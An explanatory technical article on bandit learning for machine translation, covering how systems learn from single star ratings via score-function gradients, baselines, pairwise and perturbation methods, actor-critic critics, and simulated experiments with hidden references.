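# Bandit learning for machine translation from human ratings

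## Rating one translation instead of supplying the right one

Bandit learning for machine translation is a group of methods for improving a translation system with ratings of its own output. A reader sees a translation and rates it, for example with stars or a thumbs up. The system receives only that rating, without a correct translation or ratings for other translations it might have produced. Researchers developed these methods between 2015 and about 2021, mainly at universities in Heidelberg and Maryland, and partly with Amazon and eBay. The main attraction was cost, because correct translations come from skilled people who charge by the word. Website users were already reading machine translations and could rate one in a few seconds.

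### Training on reference translations

Developers normally train a translation system on parallel text, a large collection of sentences each paired with a human translation. Training treats the human translation, called the reference translation, as the correct answer and adjusts the system's parameters to make it more probable given the source sentence.

Until the middle of the 2010s most systems were statistical. A phrase-based system of this kind holds a phrase table, which lists possible translations for short stretches of text, and a language model, which estimates how natural a string of words is in the target language. A Facebook patent by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Optimizing machine translations for user engagement*, has a simple example. German offers both "gut" and "guten" for "good", and only the context "very good" makes "sehr gut" the better choice. A log-linear formula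 combines such pieces of evidence. Each candidate translation y of a source sentence x has a list of feature values φ(x, y), and the system multiplies them by weights w:

p(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities of all candidates add up to one. The model could have very few weights. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) used 15 features, including two language models, a word-count penalty and several scores for changes in word order, so learning from feedback meant adjusting 15 weights.

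Neural systems replace the table and the hand-picked features with one large network that has millions of parameters. An encoder turns the source words into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder writes the translation from left to right. Before each word, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, using the words it has already written and a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors (the "attention" mechanism). The probability of the whole translation is the product of the word probabilities. Training raises the probability of each reference word given the reference words before it, so a single reference sentence supplies a correct answer at every position. But this doesn't train the network to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, as it must when translating. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov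 and Riezler, 2017) discusses this mismatch, called exposure bias. Learning from scores for the network's own output avoids it, which is an advantage of scores separate from their price.

### BLEU and TER

Developers also need references to measure how good a system is. The usual measure is BLEU. For each length from one to four words, it computes the share of word sequences in the system's output that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. It runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. Corpus BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set, while sentence-BLEU scores a single sentence. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a word,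 or moves a group of words. A lower rate is better.

Suppose the source is the German "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt", the reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and the system produces "heavy storm over the capital". Four of the five single words match, two of the four pairs, one of the three triples and neither of the two four-word sequences. One zero makes the geometric mean of these shares zero, so a usable translation gets a plain BLEU score of zero. Researchers therefore smooth sentence-BLEU. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) replaced a zero count with 0.01. The four-word share then becomes 0.005, and the score is the fourth root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.333 × 0.005, about 0.16, or 16 points. If both sentences end in a full stop that counts as a word, the score rises to 54. TER changes little, from 20% (one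 substitution in five words) to 17% (one in six).

Such jumps mostly average out over a test set. They matter much more when sentence-BLEU is used in place of a human rating of one sentence, as it was in most of the early experiments.

### What a reference costs and what a rating costs

Most language pairs have no large body of ready-made parallel text, so somebody would have to pay for it. *Crowdsourcing Translation* (Zaidan and Callison-Burch, 2011) cites a 2001 estimate of $0.36 a word for professional translation from Tamil into English. At that rate, even a small training corpus of 1.5 million words would cost more than half a million dollars. *Using Mechanical Turk to Build Machine Translation Evaluation Sets* (2014) gives a lower price of $0.08 to $0.10 a word for the test sets of a yearly translation workshop, which used a mix of professionals and non-professionals, but those sets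 had only two or three thousand sentences.

Judging is much cheaper than translating, even when the same kind of worker does both. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, Zaidan and Callison-Burch paid $0.10 for the translation of one Urdu sentence and $0.06 for a task in which a worker ranked 16 English translations. Judging a translation therefore cost less than half a cent, about a twenty-seventh of the price of making one. This comparison makes judging look somewhat cheaper than it is, because the workers ranked for fluency, which takes no knowledge of Urdu. Checking whether a translation keeps the meaning requires a bilingual reader or a reference translation. Even so, Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, spent only $10 to recreate judgments from a 2008 translation evaluation, with several workers judging the same items.

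Correcting the system's output, or post-editing, falls between rating a translation and writing one. It takes less work than a fresh translation but demands the same skills, and in some settings there is no time for it. Someone listening to a live machine translation of a speech could perhaps press a button for good or bad, as Sokolov and colleagues point out, but could hardly do more. Scale also favors ratings. Facebook, in *Expanding automatic machine translation to more languages*, reported nearly 6 billion translations a day and estimated that professionals could need years to translate a single day's content. If even a tiny fraction of readers left a rating, the company would have a great many ratings for free.

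A rating does not identify the errors in a translation or correct them. Three stars for "heavy storm over the capital" do not indicate that "storm" was the weak word, or that "thunderstorm" would have been better. Sokolov and colleagues acknowledged that learning from partial feedback should not be expected to beat learning from correct answers, and they wanted to study situations where correct answers are unavailable. Whether ratings save money therefore depends on how many it takes to match one reference, as well as on the price of each rating. In *Small Data, Big Impact*, Maillard, Gao and colleagues agree that paying for large datasets is often uneconomical, but they found that about 6,000 professionally translated sentence pairs already help languages with little data.

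### The bandit protocol

Learning proceeds in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. A source sentence arrives.
2. The system produces one translation.
3. A score for that translation comes back.

The system then updates its parameters, using the rule explained in the next section, and moves to the next sentence. It cannot try a second translation of the same sentence for comparison.

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, pulls one arm per round, and learns only that arm's payout. Online advertising, the standard example in this literature, has the same structure. A server picks one ad to show on a web page, and the visitor clicks or does not. The goal is to show the ad with the highest click-through rate, the probability that a visitor will click, but the server can estimate an ad's rate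 only by showing it. Showing a new ad to estimate its rate is called exploration. Showing the ad with the highest estimated rate so far is called exploitation, and it gets more clicks in the short term. The server needs to do both, because it may never discover a better ad if it only exploits, and it wastes most of its page views if it only explores.

Translation is a far harder case because it has so many arms. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, considered a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 50,000. That gives 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible outputs, and only one of them gets a score. Most bandit theory dealt with a manageable number of options, but here it is impossible to try each one even a few times. Learning can work only if a score for one translation also changes the probabilities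 of similar ones. Shared parameters make this possible, so a good score for a sentence containing "over the capital" also makes that phrase more likely in other sentences.

A translation system explores by drawing its output at random according to its own probabilities instead of always giving the most probable translation. How much it explores depends on how evenly the probability is spread. If nearly all of it is on one translation, the system exploits by producing that translation almost every time. As the probabilities become almost equal, the output gets close to random text. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, a neural system should ideally start by exploring and end with its probability concentrated on the translations its user wants.

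Bandit learning cannot start with an untrained system, however. An untrained decoder gives every word roughly the same probability, and a string of 20 random words will score close to zero whichever words they are, so the scores give the system almost nothing to learn from. Simpler tasks, such as recognising printed characters, can do without prior training, but translation needs a starting system that already produces reasonable sentences. Researchers train this system on reference translations in the usual way and use the scores only to improve it, often for a different kind of text, which is called domain adaptation. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a French-to-English system on proceedings of the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. The need for a starting system also limits the cost argument. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that ratings could extend machine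 translation to languages that researchers had ignored, but a language with no parallel text has no starting system to rate.

### Stars under a translation

The idea looked practical because rating buttons already existed. In January 2015 The Next Web's *Facebook wants users to rate its translations* reported that Facebook was testing a rating system for translated posts. The thunderstorm sentence above comes from a screenshot of the interface, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce. It shows the German original above its English translation, with a "Rate this translation" link, and the reader can give one to five stars. eBay put similar stars on its product pages. Google Translate offers only two ratings, "good" and "poor", according to Google's help page *Submit Translate feedback*. A dissatisfied user can then pick a reason, such as the wrong gender or an awkward style, and suggest a better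 translation.

Facebook's engineers soon had doubts about the question used with these buttons. In a patent the company filed in June 2016, Zhang and colleagues wrote that asking users to "rate" a translation often gave inconsistent results. Users did not know on what basis to rate, and they applied different scales. Asking whether a translation was "useable" or "understandable" worked better. The patent also covers a method without a question, in which the system shows different groups of users different translations of the same post and counts likes, shares and comments. This feedback is implicit, because the company infers it from behaviour, whereas a star rating is explicit. A patent is weak evidence, and this one gives no figures for how inconsistent the ratings were.

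### The groups and the three problems

Most of the research came from Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg University. Sokolov and colleagues, with a co-author at the telecoms company Orange, presented their method for statistical systems in 2015. In 2017 the Heidelberg group adapted it to neural systems, and Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland built their own neural system and tested it with simulated human raters. The same year, Amazon and Heidelberg ran the shared task, a public competition on translating product descriptions, and Carolin Lawrence and others at Heidelberg began to study learning from stored logs. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first of these studies to use feedback from real users, drawing on ratings and clicks from eBay. Within months, Heidelberg followed it with a controlled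 rating study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), partly to find out whether unreliable ratings explained why the eBay star ratings had been of so little use.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) surveys the main difficulties. Ratings are noisy because a sentence has many acceptable translations and people weigh their faults differently. Agreement between raters has traditionally been low, especially among non-professionals. Ratings are also sparse, since each one scores a single output out of 10^94 possible ones.

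Ratings can be biased because a rater is harsh or is judging something else, such as the product in the picture. Logs from a running service are also biased because they contain only the translations that the old system showed. Having enough people rate the same sentence reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Implicit signals such as sales have the same weakness. In Slator's *Facebook Patents Alternative to ‘Expensive’ BLEU*, the translation researcher Rico Sennrich warned that a shop that trained its translation system to increase sales might get descriptions that embellish the goods.

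The early experiments kept only one of these problems, sparsity, in full. A program computed each score from a hidden reference, so the score was perfectly consistent and exactly the quantity the system had to raise.

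## How a system can learn from the score of a single translation

In bandit learning, the system has no reference translation to make more probable, so it makes the translation it has just produced more or less probable, by an amount that depends on the rating. A single adjustment often goes in the wrong direction, but on average the adjustments improve the system.

### Expected reward and its gradient

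Let R(y) be the reward for translation y. Suppose the system translated one source sentence x over and over, each time drawing a translation at random from its own probabilities. Its average reward would be the expected reward,

J = Σ p(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible translations. (The full objective also averages over source sentences.) The system has to change its parameters so that J rises. The gradient ∇J, which lists the slope of J for each parameter, gives the direction of steepest rise. Rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities contribute slopes:

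∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y | x)

Computing this sum would take a reward for every possible translation, and the system gets one. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p ∇log p can replace ∇p:

∇J = Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x)

Every term now contains the factor p(y | x), so the sum is an average over translations drawn from the system's own distribution and can be estimated from a single draw. The system samples a translation ỹ, receives its reward R(ỹ) and computes R(ỹ) ∇log p(ỹ | x). This estimate may be far off for any one draw, but it is unbiased, meaning that its average over all draws equals ∇J.

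The estimate doesn't require a reference translation. The system can compute ∇log p(ỹ | x) from its own parameters, and the only other input is the reward, a number that can come from a reader or a program. The reward can also change in steps, as star ratings do, because the formula doesn't use its derivative. The derivation does require the system to sample from its current probabilities, so it can't simply reuse old ratings of another system's output. Methods that learn from logs have to deal with this problem.

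Statisticians call ∇log p the score function (a name unrelated to ratings), so the estimate is a score-function gradient. It is also commonly called REINFORCE, a name from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward, whether a network receives a reward after each output or a single reward after a series of steps. The second case applies when a network writes a translation word by word and a reader rates it at the end.

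### The algorithm of 2015 and its neural version

Sokolov and colleagues wrote their 2015 algorithm for log-linear systems in terms of a loss Δ between 0 and 1, which the system tries to lower. In their simulation the loss was 1 minus sentence-BLEU. The algorithm has eight lines:

1. Choose the learning rates γ_t, which set the size of each step.
2. Set the initial weights w_0, here those of the starting system.
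3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 in every round t.
4. Receive a source sentence x_t.
5. Compute the average feature vector E[φ(x_t, y)], in which each candidate counts according to its current probability.
6. Sample one translation ỹ_t from those probabilities.
7. Obtain its loss Δ(ỹ_t).
8. Set w_{t+1} = w_t − γ_t Δ(ỹ_t) (φ(x_t, ỹ_t) − E[φ(x_t, y)]).

For a log-linear model, the difference in brackets in line 8 is ∇log p, which is the feature values of the sampled translation minus those of the average candidate. Suppose one feature counts words, the sampled translation has seven words and the average candidate has five. If the loss is 0.6, the weight of that feature falls by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the learning rate, and longer translations become less probable. A loss of zero does not change the weights.

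Lines 5 and 6 are hard to carry out when the number of possible translations is very large. In the translation experiment, the starting system listed its 5,000 best candidates for each sentence, and the algorithm only reranked them. This made the average exact and sampling easy, but the system could never learn a translation missing from its list. For larger sets, the paper proposes adding random noise to the model and taking the top candidate, which gives an approximate sample.

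Kreutzer and colleagues kept the same loop for neural systems. The decoder samples one word at a time until the sentence ends or reaches a length limit. The log-probability of the whole translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes in a neural network, gives the gradient of this sum. The reward multiplies the whole gradient, so each word gets the same credit or blame.

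After the last round of their algorithm, the researchers choose the parameters that performed best on held-out sentences from the new domain. The 2015 experiments also needed this step in practice. The held-out sentences have reference translations, so references were still used to decide when to stop, although ratings replaced them in the updates. A service with no references for its new domain would need another stopping rule.

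Sampling also requires a choice about how long the system should explore. In neural entries to the 2017 shared task, Sokolov and colleagues divided the decoder's outputs by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the system explores less. They kept the temperature at 1 for the first 700,000 of about 1.3 million rounds and then multiplied it by 0.99 each round, which halves it every 69 rounds. By their formula, the learning rate fell even faster, so learning nearly stopped within the next fifty rounds and the system could use only about the first 700,000 ratings.

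### A three-candidate example

Suppose a system can produce only three translations of "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt": "heavy storm over the capital" with probability 0.6, "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" with 0.3 and "bad weather over the capital" with 0.1. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the probability-weighted mean reward is 0.56. The parameters are three numbers, called logits, that the model turns into probabilities. Raising one logit makes its translation more probable and the others less so.

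The exact gradient for each candidate's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The three gradients are −0.036, 0.072 and −0.036, so the "thunderstorm" version should gain probability and the other two should lose it.

Now the system samples "heavy storm". The slopes of its log-probability are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and multiplying them by the reward of 0.5 gives an update of 0.200, −0.150 and −0.050. This raises a translation that is worse than average and lowers the best one. The raw rule raises whatever the system samples, because a reward between 0 and 1 is never negative. It works on average only because better translations get larger updates.

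The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward. With the mean of 0.56 as the baseline, the reward for "heavy storm" is −0.06 instead of 0.5. The update becomes −0.024, 0.018 and 0.006, and the first two signs are now right.

| Sampled translation | Probability | Reward | Raw update | Update with baseline 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy storm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.200, −0.150, −0.050 | −0.024, 0.018, 0.006 |
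| heavy thunderstorm | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.480, 0.560, −0.080 | −0.144, 0.168, −0.024 |
| bad weather | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.120, −0.060, 0.180 | 0.216, 0.108, −0.324 |
| Weighted average | | 0.56 | −0.036, 0.072, −0.036 | −0.036, 0.072, −0.036 |

Both columns average to the exact gradient. A baseline b adds −b ∇log p to each update, and ∇log p averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the translation just sampled.

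The loss in the 2015 algorithm is equivalent to using a baseline of 1, because minus the loss equals the reward minus 1. This version has the opposite fault to the raw rule, since it lowers the probability of any translation the system samples, even "heavy thunderstorm", unless that translation is perfect.

### Control variates and variance

A real system doesn't know the mean reward of its candidates, so Kreutzer and colleagues used a running mean of the rewards received, called the average-reward baseline. Their formula includes the current reward in the mean, although Williams's proof assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on it. This does no harm because it only multiplies the update in round k by (k − 1)/k.

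Baselines are a case of a general technique from simulation called control variates. Let X be a noisy quantity whose mean is wanted, and let Y be another quantity that varies along with X and has a known mean. Subtracting c(Y − mean of Y) from X leaves the mean of X unchanged, and the variance becomes

Var(X − cY) = Var(X) + c² Var(Y) − 2c Cov(X, Y)

If X and Y rise and fall together, the covariance is positive and a suitable c makes the last term outweigh the second. The best value is c = Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y). (Kreutzer and colleagues print Var(X) in the denominator, but that doesn't follow from the formula.) For learning from ratings, X is the raw update, Y is ∇log p and c is the baseline.

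In the example, the variance summed over the three logits is 0.201 for the raw update, 0.122 for the loss version and 0.024 with the mean reward as baseline. The best possible single baseline, 0.573, lowers it barely further. With fewer wrong steps, the system needs fewer ratings, which matters because a person has to give each one. Williams had no theory for choosing a baseline but concluded from many experiments that a running average could greatly speed up learning. In the simulations of Kreutzer and colleagues, it also raised the final BLEU score by about one point.

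A weakness of the running mean is that it is the same for every sentence, although some sentences are much easier to translate than others. If the earlier sentences were easy and the running mean was 0.9, the system would lower the probability of any of the three candidates in the example when it sampled them, even the best one. The average update would still be correct, but the running mean would reduce the variance much less.

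### What the convergence theorem covers

Unbiased steps don't by themselves guarantee that a system settles down. For that, Sokolov and colleagues used a 1973 theorem by Boris Polyak and Yakov Tsypkin. It applies to any process w_{t+1} = w_t − γ_t s_t that tries to lower a function J, here the expected loss, and it has four conditions:

- J has a lower bound, and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance that the weights move, for some constant L.
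- The average step doesn't point uphill, or ∇J(w_t) · E[s_t] ≥ 0.
- The average squared length of s_t is finite.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

The second condition holds because the average of s_t is the gradient, so its product with the gradient is the gradient's squared length. The third holds because the loss is at most 1 and the feature vectors have a maximum length B, so the average squared length of s_t is at most 4B². Learning rates of γ_t = 1/t meet the fourth condition because they shrink slowly enough for the weights to move any distance and quickly enough for the noise to die out. The theorem then implies that J(w_t) converges, with probability one, to its value at a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

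J averages over all source sentences that might arrive, so Sokolov and colleagues read the result as a guarantee for unseen text too. This assumes that new sentences keep arriving from one fixed distribution. Their experiment instead went through the same 43,194 sentences 100 times, and the text on a real website changes with the seasons.

A critical point need not be the best solution, because the expected loss of a translation system has many local optima and the theorem doesn't establish which one the system will reach. A system can also get stuck in practice if it gives one translation nearly all the probability. If "heavy storm" had a probability of 0.999 and the other two shared the rest, the slope for "heavy thunderstorm" would fall from 0.072 to about 0.00015, and the system would sample it once in 2,000 draws. Williams described the same danger for a simple learner with two options.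 Each step favors the better option on average, but there is always some chance that early luck will make the learner settle on the worse one.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) partly filled this gap in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, with an analysis that also allows constant learning rates. To bring the average squared gradient below ε, the algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many ratings. The bound also grows in proportion to the variance of the updates, which is why baselines matter. In a companion paper, *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues reported that the 2015 method took 3.8 million rounds to reach its best result on development data, for a reranker with 15 weights. They called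 this impractical with real users.

The theorem also doesn't limit how bad the translations may be while the system is learning, and users have to read those translations. Some later theory deals with regret, the loss a learner accumulates compared with a good fixed solution. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) extends regret bounds to structured outputs when feedback is partial or late, but its bandit experiments were on classification, a much smaller problem than translation.

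The most serious limit is systematic error in the ratings. Random noise is tolerable because it adds variance but leaves the average update unchanged, as when a reader gives one star too many as often as one too few. But if readers who know no German gave "bad weather over the capital" 0.9 for its natural English, the system would learn to prefer it, and the proof would still hold. Nguyen and colleagues called it highly unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the score is exactly what the system should optimize.

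### Asking which of two translations is better

Because people often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one, the 2016 papers included a version that learns from pairwise preferences. Each round, the system samples one translation from its usual distribution and a second from a reversed distribution, where the weights have the opposite sign, so the least probable candidates become the most probable. In the three-candidate example, the reversed probabilities are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. The rater then says which translation is better. The system changes its weights only if the rater prefers the second, because that means it ranked the pair wrongly.

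If the system draws "heavy storm" first and "heavy thunderstorm" second, and the rater prefers the second, the update is −0.51, 1.08 and −0.57. It raises the preferred translation and lowers the other two, including the one the rater never saw.

A third version, cross-entropy minimization, came from optimization theory. Its objective is convex, so it has no inferior local optima, and in theory it needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε² (with ε now measuring the distance from the best value of the objective). To estimate the gradient from one sample, the system must divide the reward by the probability of the sampled translation, so a rare translation causes a huge update. In the translation experiments, probabilities below 0.005 were treated as 0.005 to limit this effect, but some rewards were still multiplied by 200. If the model could assign any probabilities, minimizing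 this objective would make them proportional to the rewards. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.53 and 0.13 and a mean reward of 0.62, whereas always choosing the best translation would give 0.8.

Sokolov and colleagues compared the three versions on French-to-English translation with a large set of features. The table shows how many rounds each version needed to reach its best result on development data, and two constants the researchers measured during training.

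| Objective | Rounds to best result | Variance of the updates | Estimate of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 370,000 | 0.0003 | 1.63 |
| Pairwise preference (better or worse) | 115,000 | 0.00004 | 0.08 |
| Cross-entropy | 281,000 | 35 | 0.54 |

The pairwise version was the fastest. The convex objective lost most of its theoretical advantage because its variance was about 100,000 times that of the expected loss. This comparison of variances is imperfect because variance depends on the size of the feedback. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the variance a hundredfold without making any rating more informative. The number of rounds each version took is better evidence, although the learning rates were tuned separately and the pairwise rate was ten times that of the expected loss. On a second task, finding noun phrases in English sentences, the pairwise version was again the fastest,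 but its variance was no longer consistently the lowest, and the expected loss gave the best final result.

A pairwise round also takes more work from the reader, who must read two translations, one of them chosen because the system scores it low. In neural systems, the reversed distribution produced sentences that were neither fluent nor related to the source. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore drew only one word of the second translation, at a random position, from the reversed distribution and the rest from the usual one. They argued that, under certain assumptions, the two samples can partly cancel each other's noise, because an average has lower variance when the quantities in it vary in opposite directions. Training was fast, but in simulation the neural pairwise version improved translations much less than the expected-reward version did.

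### Changing the weights instead of sampling translations

A system can also explore by disturbing its parameters. The 2015 paper adapted a method called dueling bandits, which Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims had developed for search engines. Each round has these steps:

1. Pick a random direction u and form a second set of weights, w + δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Produce the most probable translation under each set of weights.
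3. Compare the scores of the two translations.
4. If the second is better, move the weights a little way along u. Otherwise leave them alone.

The method needs no probabilities or gradients. In the 2015 simulation, it learned faster and more smoothly than the one-score algorithm and ended at a similar BLEU. But it used two scores per round instead of one, which Sokolov and colleagues counted as twice the effort. When both sets of weights lead to the same translation, the system learns nothing from that round.

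A system can learn from the score of a single translation by comparing it with the running mean of past scores instead of with a second translation. The system adds random noise to its weights and shows the most probable translation under the changed weights. If the score beats the running mean, it moves its weights in the direction of the noise, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The Heidelberg researchers entered such a system in the 2017 shared task. The attraction of this method, called parameter perturbation, is that it trains on the most probable translation, which is what a system in use always gives, whereas the sampling algorithms raise the average reward of random translations.

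The drawback is that the number of rounds needed grows with the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a random direction is usually nearly at right angles to the useful one, so each score reveals very little. *Sparse Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization with an Application to Bandit Structured Prediction* (Sokolov, Hitschler and Riezler, 2018) gives a general bound on the number of rounds that grows with the cube of the number of disturbed parameters. It also proves that it is enough to disturb and count only the parameters for features that can occur with the current sentence. This helps a model with two million word features, of which a sentence uses a few, much more than it helps a neural network, because most of a network's parameters take part in every translation. The method suits small models best, and in the paper's simulation it did better than the gradient algorithm on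 a translation task with few features.

### Giving each word its own baseline

A rating covers the whole sentence, but the system chose the words one by one. Working out which choices raised or lowered the rating is called the credit assignment problem. Subtracting the average-reward baseline of 0.56 gives "heavy storm over the capital" a reward of −0.06, which applies to all five words. The system therefore makes "over", "the" and "capital" less probable, although nothing is wrong with them. Williams found learning from a single final reward especially slow for this reason.

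Nguyen and colleagues gave each position in the sentence a baseline of its own. Their algorithm, advantage actor-critic, has two networks. The actor is the translation system. The critic is a second encoder-decoder that reads the source sentence and the words written so far (the prefix) and estimates V, the reward that the finished translation will get on average if the actor continues from there. The update for each word is

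(R − V(prefix before the word)) ∇log p(word | prefix, x)

With the three candidates above, the correct values of V are easy to compute. Before the first word, V is the overall mean of 0.56. After "heavy" it is 0.60, because "bad weather" is no longer possible. After "heavy storm" it is 0.50, since only one ending remains. When the system samples "heavy storm over the capital" and receives 0.5, the words count as follows:

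- "heavy": 0.50 − 0.56 = −0.06
- "storm": 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10
- "over", "the" and "capital": 0.50 − 0.50 = 0

The weak word gets the largest penalty, and the harmless words after it get none. "Heavy" is still penalized somewhat, though it wasn't the mistake. This error averages out only over many samples, because "heavy thunderstorm" earns the same first word +0.24. The critic therefore prevents a word from being penalized for earlier mistakes but not for later ones.

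The critic has to learn these values from the same ratings. After each round, it updates its estimates to reduce the squared difference between the final reward and its estimate for each prefix of the sampled translation. Few prefixes occur twice, so it must generalize from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues first trained the critic on the starting system's translations of the original parallel text, before bandit learning began. A wrong estimate adds noise but leaves the average update correct because, as with any baseline, the estimate doesn't depend on the word that comes next.

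Nguyen and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious critic, which estimates the value of every possible next word. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had used one successfully for translation, but their critic could see the reference during training, and their system received a reward after each word. Nguyen and colleagues had neither advantage and couldn't get reasonable results. Such a critic must estimate values for 50,000 words at each position, nearly all of which the system never tries, and it tends to overrate the untried ones. The actor then learns from these errors, because the critic's estimates replace the rewards instead of only being subtracted from them. The simpler critic averages over next words by their probability, so unlikely words hardly affect it. Using a second network still slows training. A batch of 64 sentences took 41 seconds with the actor and critic, compared with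 18 seconds for ordinary training on references.

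## Simulations with scores computed from hidden references

The first experiments with bandit learning for translation used a program instead of human raters. It scored each output against a reference translation hidden from the learner.

Because no human has to rate the translations, researchers can run millions of rounds, repeat them with other random seeds and test several algorithms on the same sentences. They can also train another system on the references with ordinary supervised learning, then measure how much of the gap between the starting system and the supervised one bandit learning closes.

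The program is easier to learn from than people are, because it always gives the same translation the same score. It is also stricter, because it rewards closeness to one particular wording. A reader who finds "heavy storm over the capital" clear might give it five stars, while smoothed sentence-BLEU gives it 16 points out of 100. Success in such a simulation therefore shows that an algorithm can raise a consistent score, but not that people's ratings would be consistent enough or would reward the same translations. The evaluation also favors the simulated learner, because it measures overlap with references, as the training score does. A system that learned from people might improve in ways that BLEU misses.

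### From parliamentary debates to news and talks

In their 2015 simulation, Sokolov and colleagues adapted the 15 weights of a French-to-English phrase-based system from parliamentary debates to news commentary. The starting system had a corpus BLEU of 0.2579 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on 2,007 test sentences, and tuning the same weights on references from the new domain raised it to 0.2854. Learning from one score per round reached 0.2705, closing 46% of that gap. The dueling-bandit method, which gets two scores per round, reached 0.2731, closing 55%. The gap was small partly because the starting system's language model already included English news commentary.

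The bandit algorithm used far more feedback than tuning on references did, and gained less than half as much. The tuning used references for 1,057 sentences, while the algorithm used 4.3 million scores in its 100 passes, or about 4,000 for every reference. At the Mechanical Turk prices for judging and translating, the scores would have cost about 150 times as much as the references. A reference is more useful than a rating because a program can use it to score all 5,000 candidates for a sentence, whereas a rating covers only one. The researchers had not tried to minimize feedback, so the algorithm might have managed with less, but it is not obvious that it could have managed with thousands of times less.

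The test score also jumped up and down from one checkpoint to the next, and Sokolov and colleagues concluded that sentence-BLEU was difficult to learn from one score at a time. They suggested that work with real users should rely on the amount of editing a translation needs or on graded judgments.

In their 2017 neural experiments, Kreutzer and colleagues replaced sentence-BLEU with a smoother score called gGLEU. It pools word sequences of every length up to a maximum and takes the lower of precision (the share of the output's sequences found in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences found in the output). With sequences of up to four words, the output "heavy storm over the capital" shares 7 of its 14 sequences with the reference "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and scores 0.50. Adding a full stop to both sentences raises gGLEU to 0.61, while it raises smoothed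 sentence-BLEU from 0.16 to 0.54.

The researchers also trained the neural system on parliamentary debates first, then adapted it separately to news commentary (40,000 sentences) and TED talks (153,000). The table gives BLEU on the 100-point scale for the version that splits rare words into smaller units. The last two rows show how well each adapted system still translated parliamentary debates.

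| Test text | Starting system | Scores only | Scores with average-reward baseline | Further training on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News commentary | 27.20 | 30.09 | 31.28 | 33.31 |
| TED talks | 24.35 | 28.54 | 30.24 | 36.23 |
| Debates, after adapting to news | 31.81 | 30.09 | 29.88 | 27.14 |
| Debates, after adapting to TED | 31.81 | 30.03 | 29.84 | 23.39 |

The best gains were 4.08 points on news commentary, about two thirds of the gap, and 5.89 points on TED talks, about half of the gap. Log-linear systems had gained at most 0.82 points on the same news task. The average-reward baseline added 1.2 points on news and 1.7 on TED. In a word-based version, it added 1.0 and 0.7.

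The value of the scores depends on how many references exist. A network trained only on the TED references reached 32.81, more than the bandit system achieved after starting from a network trained on parliamentary text. Training only on the 40,000 news references gave 23.01, well below the starting system.

These gains also depended on training on the same sentences repeatedly, for up to 20 passes, whereas a website visitor rates a post perhaps once. The best news system had used 755,000 scores when it peaked, or about 19 per sentence, and the TED system had used about five per sentence. On each pass the system sampled a new translation and the program compared it with the same reference. Over 19 passes the system might well learn that "heavy thunderstorm" scores higher than "heavy storm", a comparison that the bandit protocol rules out.

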